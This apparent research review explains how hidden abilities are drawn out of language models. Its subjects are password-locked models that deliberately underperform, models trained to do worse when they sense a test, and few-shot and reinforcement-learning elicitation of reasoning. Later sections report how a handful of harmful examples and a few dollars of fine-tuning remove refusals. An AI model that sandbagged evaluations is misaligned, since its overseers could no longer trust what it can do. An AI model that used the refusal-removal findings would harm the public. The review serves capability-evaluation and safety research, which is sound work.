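### Poor demonstrations and cheap labels

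More data doesn't make up for poor demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, they ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password, however many examples they trained on. They probably surpassed Llama-7B because its mistakes were hard to imitate exactly.

Correct demonstrations can have the same problem if the model can't imitate them well. When the task was to explain faulty code, training on the reference explanations left the locked model well below the ceiling. Training it on explanations written by the strong model, which had the same pretraining, brought it close to the ceiling. So a demonstration's style and method can matter as well as its correctness.

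Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 could do better than the earlier model, fine-tuning on those demonstrations may not have brought out its full ability. The same problem would arise with a model that surpasses human experts, because nobody could write demonstrations as good as its best work.

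Even training on a few bad demonstrations, drawn from the same weak source that the researchers had used for locking, raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that some of the locks were fragile enough for almost any further training to disturb them.

A tester who can't afford many good labels may be able to buy a lot of mediocre ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on questions with two possible answers. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a less reliable one, from a small model with half a billion weights, cost $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels, then on the good ones.

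With $64 or less, buying only cheap, unreliable labels worked best, because 640 of them were more useful than the 64 reliable labels the same money could buy. With $256 to $512, a mix of the two worked best, and somewhere around $1,000 it became better to buy only reliable labels. The best average accuracy was 70% with a budget of about $65, 77% with about $257, 82% with about $1,025 and 87% with about $4,097. Guessing would give 50%.

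Cheap labels helped at first because they were correct often enough for the model to learn what the task was. Their benefit ran out as training converged, and after that only better labels could improve the result. This fits the ceiling that Greenblatt and colleagues found with Llama-7B's answers. Weak examples can bring out part of an ability, but recovering the rest requires a more accurate training signal.

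Adding two example questions with answers to every fine-tuning prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost. Unreliable answers helped almost as much as reliable ones, probably because the examples worked by making it clearer what kind of task it was.

Mallen and Belrose concede that the line between eliciting an ability and teaching a new one can be unclear. They argue that their results mostly reflect elicitation, because training on a few dozen or a few hundred examples improved the model's answers to unrelated questions that the training set contained no information about. Their method may overstate how many examples elicitation needs. They replaced the Llama models' output layer with a randomly initialized one, so some of the training went into connecting existing knowledge to the new layer.

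### Rewards without demonstrations

Even without good demonstrations, a tester may be able to recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried to unlock their models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

Suppose the locked model gets 1% of answers right, and each round of training uses the best 64 of its 640 attempts. The first round yields about 6 correct answers, and wrong ones chosen at random fill the other 58 places. Correct answers make up about 10% of this training set. If the model learns to match that rate, the second round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the whole set.

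Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts in total. If the model were right once in 100,000 attempts and its success rate stayed the same, it would have about a 27% chance of producing even one correct answer in those rounds. Without a correct answer, there is nothing useful to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves those problems. When the researchers had locked models to produce random tokens, there were essentially no successes to reinforce. More detailed rewards, such as a score for how close an answer was to correct, sped up training somewhat but didn't change the overall result.

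A few mediocre demonstrations can give reinforcement learning the starting point it needs. When Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned a locked model on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but still weak, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier than the model's test score would suggest worked best. Longer training might have made the model imitate Pythia-7B's mediocre answers too consistently, leaving reinforcement learning less variety to choose from, although the study does not establish the reason.

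Reinforcement learning also needs much more data than training on good demonstrations. It used tens of thousands of scored answers on tasks where one demonstration was often enough.

Later work has found the same weakness in newer models. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that about 80 steps of training on demonstrations restored the coding ability of a weakly locked Qwen3-14B, and about 100 steps restored that of a strongly locked one. Reinforcement learning failed on the strongly locked model. It can also fail on models that nobody has locked. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama models learned little from reinforcement learning with scarce data or unreliable rewards unless they had first trained on written-out reasoning. Failure to learn from rewards therefore doesn't by itself suggest that a model is hiding something.

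### Locks that are harder to open

In Greenblatt's main experiments, the researchers added the lock to an already trained model. If fine-tuning usually adds only a wrapper, such a lock might be unusually easy to remove. To check, they trained small models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start of training.

Each problem gave the models four digits and the names of some simple functions to apply in order. For example, the correct answer to one problem with the digits 1 6 1 8 was 0 9 0 7 after the first function and 0 0 7 9 after the second. The models could use 32 functions, but without the password they treated half of these as leaving the digits unchanged.

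Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking similar models that had acquired the lock through fine-tuning. Locks added by fine-tuning were also harder to remove if the researchers had used more data to create them. Every model needed little data to unlock, so how firmly it was locked mattered much less than whether it had learned the functions at all. These are tiny models with an artificial task, and the factor of two to four might not carry over to large ones.

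In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models more robust in a different way, by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity. They then compared several ways of recovering the hidden ability, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and a coding task. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on the coding task. Steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity, failed. They recommended that testers use fine-tuning.

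Fine-tuning doesn't always work, though. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports results for two password-locked versions of Mistral, each averaged over five fine-tuning runs:

| Method | Locked base model | Locked chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% |
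| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |

Both models clearly had the ability, since five examples in the prompt brought it out. The fine-tuning runs failed to bring it out for some other reason, such as the choice of data or settings. Results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 17 percentage points when all the base model's weights were trained. One unsuccessful run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

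Circuit breaking may not always make a lock stronger. In the same study, fine-tuning with LoRA brought the circuit-broken versions to 55% and 34%, higher than the versions with only a password. A lock may resist one method but not another, so ranking locks by strength makes little sense without saying what the tester is allowed to do.

### How far artificial locks resemble natural ones

*Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models. One is to find out whether capability tests work on models that perform below their ability, and the other is to learn how well an organization could hide what its models can do. The later experiments are much less informative about the second question. In a post about their study, Roger and Greenblatt note that a developer who wanted to hide a capability could probably rig the fine-tuning as well.

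Password-locked models are a closer but still imperfect comparison for models that hide abilities on their own. A password-locked model follows a simple rule about one sentence in the prompt, whereas a natural failure to show an ability might depend on the context in much more complicated ways. The strong behavior is also unusually easy to bring out in password-locked models, because researchers trained them to produce it whenever the password appeared. An ability that a model learned in pretraining but never used for the task might take more examples to bring out.

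Reinforcement learning may also have had an unrealistic advantage. The weak model had first learned to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers somewhat resembled good ones. The answers of a model that deliberately avoids good answers might have no such resemblance. Such a model might also influence what it learns from training, for example by improving only on problems like the ones in the demonstrations. Greenblatt's models had no goals of their own and did not do this, so their good transfer between domains may overstate how well training would transfer in a model that did.

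Roger and Greenblatt nevertheless expect demonstrations to work well even on models that hide their abilities strategically. They think it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on any set of tasks as narrow as the mathematics problems. The post gives the probability as "0.8%", presumably a typo for 80%. But the forecast assumes ideal demonstrations, which may be the hardest thing to get for the most worrying capabilities.

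Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. By changing a small part of the models' internal activity, they recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions without further training. In one small model that they examined closely, they moved the internal signal from its locked value toward its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply about 61% of the way along. If other locks work like this, it may help explain why one demonstration can do almost as much as 512. Training would only have to push the signal past the threshold, and pushing it further would make little difference.

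Le and colleagues then trained models without a password, using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers when the prompt suggested a test and right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of these hints and used new wording in the final test, so the models had to detect that they were being tested rather than match a fixed phrase. One model scored 85% normally and 4% when the prompt suggested a test. The same kind of intervention recovered about 99% of the difference between the two scores.

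Le and colleagues call this form of hiding arguably more natural, and the result suggests that the switch-like structure isn't limited to passwords. But they still trained the model to underperform and chose the situations in which it would. Its 4% score on multiple-choice questions is also far below chance, so it must have known many of the right answers to avoid them. Any tester would notice that, whereas Greenblatt's models imitated a plausible weaker model. The internal signal that mattered in models locked by reinforcement learning also differed from the one in password-locked models, and the intervention failed on models with circuit breaking. Le and colleagues did not measure how many demonstrations would unlock the models trained with reinforcement learning, so the counts from password-locked models remain the best available estimate for that kind of hiding.

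## Drawing out reasoning with a few examples, and why model size matters

Researchers can confirm that a password-locked model has a hidden ability by entering the password, but they can't check an ordinary model this way. If an ordinary model's score rises sharply after training on a few examples, the main evidence that it already had the ability is how little training it needed.

*LIMA* (2023) made a general claim of this kind, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a pretrained model a good assistant. To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent, helpful style.

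Later training can do more than set a style, though. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 LIMA-style examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked much better on grade-school mathematics and multi-step questions, although the mathematical ability could still have come from pretraining.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more exact by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. It takes the hypothesis to mean that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to do well at mathematics, translation and following instructions. But an ability that pretraining puts within reach can still take a long program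 to bring out. For models partway through their training, strong performance often took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training brought this below a kilobyte.

### A thousand reasoning traces or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on difficult mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. A reasoning trace is a written-out attempt at a problem, including any checks and corrections, that ends in an answer. After fine-tuning, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 8. When the researchers also made it reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it solved 17.

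An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the training answers correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 solutions when nearly half are wrong, so this result is good evidence that the training drew out ability the model already had.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. (The starting scores differ because the two studies tested the model differently.) Its average over ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. Several of these tests were in Chinese, although the training data contained no Chinese problems. Fine-tuning the model instead on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions lowered the average to 32.3%.

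Such small datasets take a lot of work to make. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used strong models to filter out the easier ones, and examined the solutions themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from about 59,000. Choosing at random, or only for variety or length, lowered AIME scores by about 30 percentage points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the 1,000.

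The traces also came largely from stronger reasoning models, so the base model could have learned new methods from them. To see how much the base model mattered, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the newer model reached 94.8%. The newer model differed mainly in having better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. Some of the gap probably existed before fine-tuning, but the examples weren't enough by themselves.

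### What millions of examples add

Training on OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of mathematics problems and solutions, kept improving performance with up to 14.3 million instructions, which is odd if a few hundred examples are enough to elicit reasoning. The Interconnects newsletter's *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* presents this as the main counterargument to the view that post-training extracts what the base model already has. It replies that most of the improvement comes near the beginning, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can go much further than millions of demonstrations. It accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it's hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

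The reply explains the early gains better than the late ones. Later examples may teach less common techniques or make the model more reliable with techniques it already has, and accuracy alone can't show which. Muennighoff and colleagues also compare their model with one that scored 72.6% on AIME after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that score. Each dataset came from a different stronger model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of quantity alone. Still, the small-data results show only that a few examples can produce a large improvement, not that more would be useless.

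### The same traces in smaller models

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reduced the number of traces to 29. The researchers used these traces, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse.

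One possible explanation is that a larger model has more weights to adjust. To check, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest kind. This trained only 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but still improved performance substantially. The result fits the earlier experiments, where training very few parameters brought out an ability, and suggests that the larger model benefited from what its weights already contained.

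The smaller models' loss on held-out traces fell, so they became better at predicting the text of a reasoning trace, but they didn't become much better at solving problems. Perhaps they learned to reason at length but made too many mistakes along the way. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but 200 steps only 13% of the time. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete 200 steps without error 82% of the time.

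More data may get a small model past this stage. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on increasing numbers of traces for competitive programming. Scores first fell, then rose steadily, faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. A small model that gets worse after a few dozen traces might therefore improve after many more, but by then the training may be teaching the skill as well as drawing it out.

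### Predicting when an ability will appear

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models improve, with scores staying near the level of guessing until a certain point and then starting to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict that point using only models that had not yet reached it. They took versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, saved at different stages of pretraining, and tested them both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still.

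They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, which is lower for stronger models, and described its accuracy as

B + A × max(E − L, 0).

Accuracy stays at a floor B until the loss drops below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. With D fine-tuning examples, that point is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when an ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the small number of examples in the prompt.

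Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 1.8 with prompting alone, 1.9 after fine-tuning on 500 examples and 2.0 after 5,000. A model with a loss of 1.95 would seem to lack the ability when prompted or fine-tuned on 500 examples, but would show it after 5,000. A slightly stronger model, with a loss of 1.85, would need only 500 examples.

The method predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 nats of loss (about 0.14 bits per token) on all four benchmarks in the study, including grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. In some cases, it worked with models trained on a quarter of the computing power that the ability required. The results show that model strength and fine-tuning data can partly substitute for each other, so the number of examples an ability takes depends on the model and will probably fall for its successor. They don't show whether fine-tuning elicited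 the ability or taught it, and in the weakest models it may well have taught it.

### One problem and a million attempts

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, rewarding correct answers. With the best problem they found, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

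Another problem, which worked nearly as well, asks for the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048. It gave the correctly rounded answer, 12.7, in 57.8% of 128 attempts, while the answer key said 12.8. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from this problem.

The model trained on a single problem but answered it about 1.6 million times, producing 1,024 scored answers per step over the 1,540 steps it took to reach its best average. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising after that.

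The gain varied greatly between models. These are scores on MATH500, with the wind problem as the single training problem:

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.6% |

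Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, only 60% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers on MATH500 had a result in the required box, and some ended in a meaningless repeated word. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the score still rose to 65.4%, about four fifths of the full gain. The last model in the table had already been through post-training and had little left to gain.

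Wang and colleagues also put the wind problem and its solution in the prompt, without training the model. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached with training. This is stronger evidence of an existing ability than the training result, because the weights didn't change. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

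A model's size matters mainly as a rough guide to what it has already learned. Wang's model and the one trained on 29 traces both had 1.5 billion weights, but Wang's gained a lot and the other gained little or nothing. Wang's model had extra mathematics in its pretraining, and it learned from its own answers, so it never had to imitate reasoning that was too hard for it. It also had a formatting problem that was easy to correct.

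### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it more often solves ones it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

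Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 60%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 60%. The training has made the model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning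 makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read through solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On grade-school mathematics, the base model reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. Results were similar on programming problems, where a program must pass a series of tests and is hard to get right by luck.

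By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored higher than its base model no matter how many attempts both had. The improvements from *s1* and *LIMO*, which also used stronger models' traces, may therefore come partly from teaching the models new abilities.

Other researchers think Yue's models hadn't trained for long enough. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, argues that after prolonged reinforcement learning, models can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides are right about different stages of training, because early training favors solutions the model already prefers and longer training encourages exploration. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025),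 the base models never solved certain types of programming problem in a large number of attempts. During training, the models received almost no reward for a long period, then rose abruptly to near-perfect accuracy.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what small models learned beforehand by pretraining them on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and even on problems with 15 to 20. It failed to extend the models' reasoning to a type of story problem that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough.

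This explains much of the disagreement, since popular mathematics and coding tests are on subjects that pretraining already covers well. Newer evidence is broadly consistent with this explanation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the grade-school problems it examined that a model got right only after training. In a longer run, however, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, described in the paper as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

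Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers by changing only a small share of the tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

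Reinforcement learning can add ability even when each of the new tokens was already plausible under the base model, though some researchers argue otherwise from results like these, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the base model makes each correctly 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. For any realistic number of attempts, a model that finds it reliably has a new ability.

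A falling pass@256 can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while more stopped being solvable. Chance could account for part of these changes, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has an almost 50% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The paper's second experiment is more convincing. When the model trained only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

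Ordinary reinforcement learning gets little from such problems because it lacks correct answers to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. A few dozen outside examples can therefore extend what a model can solve, if the problems are only slightly too hard for it.

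## How few examples undo safety training

Removing a refusal can take even fewer examples than Cai and colleagues used, because the model can already do the task and training only has to stop it from declining.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 examples, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complied. They then gave the models 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got the most harmful grade on 1.8% of requests. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, it did so on 88.8%. Training on 100 examples raised this only to 91.8%.

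Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat was slightly more resistant. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100.

Three other groups published similar results within weeks. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight open-weight models from five organizations. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's strongest model at the time. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used a larger relative of Qi's Llama model. Lermen's group kept its dataset private to make misuse harder.

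| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% harmful | 88.8% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | Not given | 0.3% harmful | 50.0% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | Not given | 0.3% harmful | 80.0% harmful |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models with 7 or 13 billion weights | 100 | One hour on one graphics processor | 0–25.5% harmful | 98–99.5% harmful |
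| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% harmful | 94.9% harmful |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | 95% refused | 0.6% refused |

The outcomes aren't strictly comparable. Qi's figures count only answers given the worst grade, while Zhan's also count partly harmful ones. Lermen's figures count refusals, so they don't measure how useful the other answers were. The two highest costs also include preparing the examples. Zhan and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning itself would cost about $63.

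The 340 examples used on GPT-4 were more than necessary. With about 30, Zhan and colleagues still got harmful answers to nearly all their test requests, although more of the answers were only partly harmful. Yang and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-13B-Chat to 93.0% of test requests with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100 and 100% with 500. They report that the model's safety training used about 100,000 examples, 1,000 times as many as the 100 that undid it.

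Zhan's 340 examples totaled 87,743 tokens. That is far fewer than the 305 million tokens O'Brien's models were trained on without regaining the biology knowledge that had been filtered out of their original training data.

### Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

Because most people who fine-tune a chat model want to adapt it to a job, such as tutoring students, Qi and colleagues also trained their two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through one collection raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second collection raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. These effects are much smaller than those of harmful examples, but a developer who assumes the original safety training is still in place might not notice them.

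Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, with each version trained on 1,600 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, and in one it rose from 24.3% to 91.7%.

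In the main set of runs, training on general instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions, while training on mathematics or medical questions did so in only 3 of 42. All three were versions of the same model, trained on mathematics. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 points apart, so a developer has to test each fine-tuned model to know whether it still refuses.

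### Counts on newer models

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) repeated the ten-example experiment on two models from 2024. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% to 74% of harmful requests across three test sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 69% to 75%. These figures fall between the 50.0% and 88.8% that Qi's models reached with ten examples in 2023. Because the tests and graders differed, the comparison can't show whether refusals had become modestly easier or harder to remove in these models, but it does rule out their having become many times harder to remove.

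For a model from 2025, the best available count is 64 examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 64 harmful examples and graded its answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 2024, scored 0.93. Both scores were slightly higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families, so being larger did not protect these models.

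Hossain and colleagues made 30 attempts on each large model and reported the most harmful result, so a single attempt would often produce a less harmful one. But they didn't try fewer than 64 examples on these models, so the minimum needed may well be lower.

The number of examples needed therefore seems to have stayed in the tens, at least for models without special defenses against fine-tuning. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so the newest models may have stronger refusals. The processor time needed has clearly fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing safety training took hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For Llama 3 70B, the processor time cost less than $2.50.

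### A change in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behavior much as it was.

In one of their experiments, the base model, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a standard refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning "I cannot" rarely continues with instructions. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening likely.

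The researchers also compared the two models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the start, so the examples don't show how to stop halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

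Safety training mainly changes the start of a model's answers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses that change. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples in the 2024 study, its predictions shifted most at the start of the answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Undoing safety training also takes little information. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request only once in 100 times. Encoding the choice to comply then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the model applies that choice to all later requests, further examples add little information. "Answer instead of refusing" is a single rule, like those in Donoway's artificial cases.

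*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but harmful fine-tuning can change more than the first few words of an answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a code-writing model's answers to 110 harmful requests after such fine-tuning. In 83 of them, the model began by refusing and then produced harmful content anyway, so the fine-tuning must also have changed what follows a refusal.

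### What remains inside the model

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on harmless data might make a model forget its safety training. The model might, for example, lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and so stop refusing.

Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple calculation that uses a model's internal activity to sort requests into harmful and harmless. They fitted one to each original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probes separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly at the last token of the request in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests.

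The results were different at the last position before the answer begins. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, measured relative to the spread of the scores, typically shrank to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals and to 87% in the other versions. The gap tended to be smaller in versions that complied more with harmful requests. The fine-tuned models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this had less influence on the state from which they began to answer.

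A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Still, the same pattern appears after harmful fine-tuning. After Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. New probes, fitted to the fine-tuned models, could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy.

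The parts of the model that produce refusals may be damaged more. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the patterns of internal activity associated with refusing as training progressed. Harmful requests activated these patterns less and less, and the patterns themselves shifted, so the refusal mechanism did not stay intact.

### Willingness and ability

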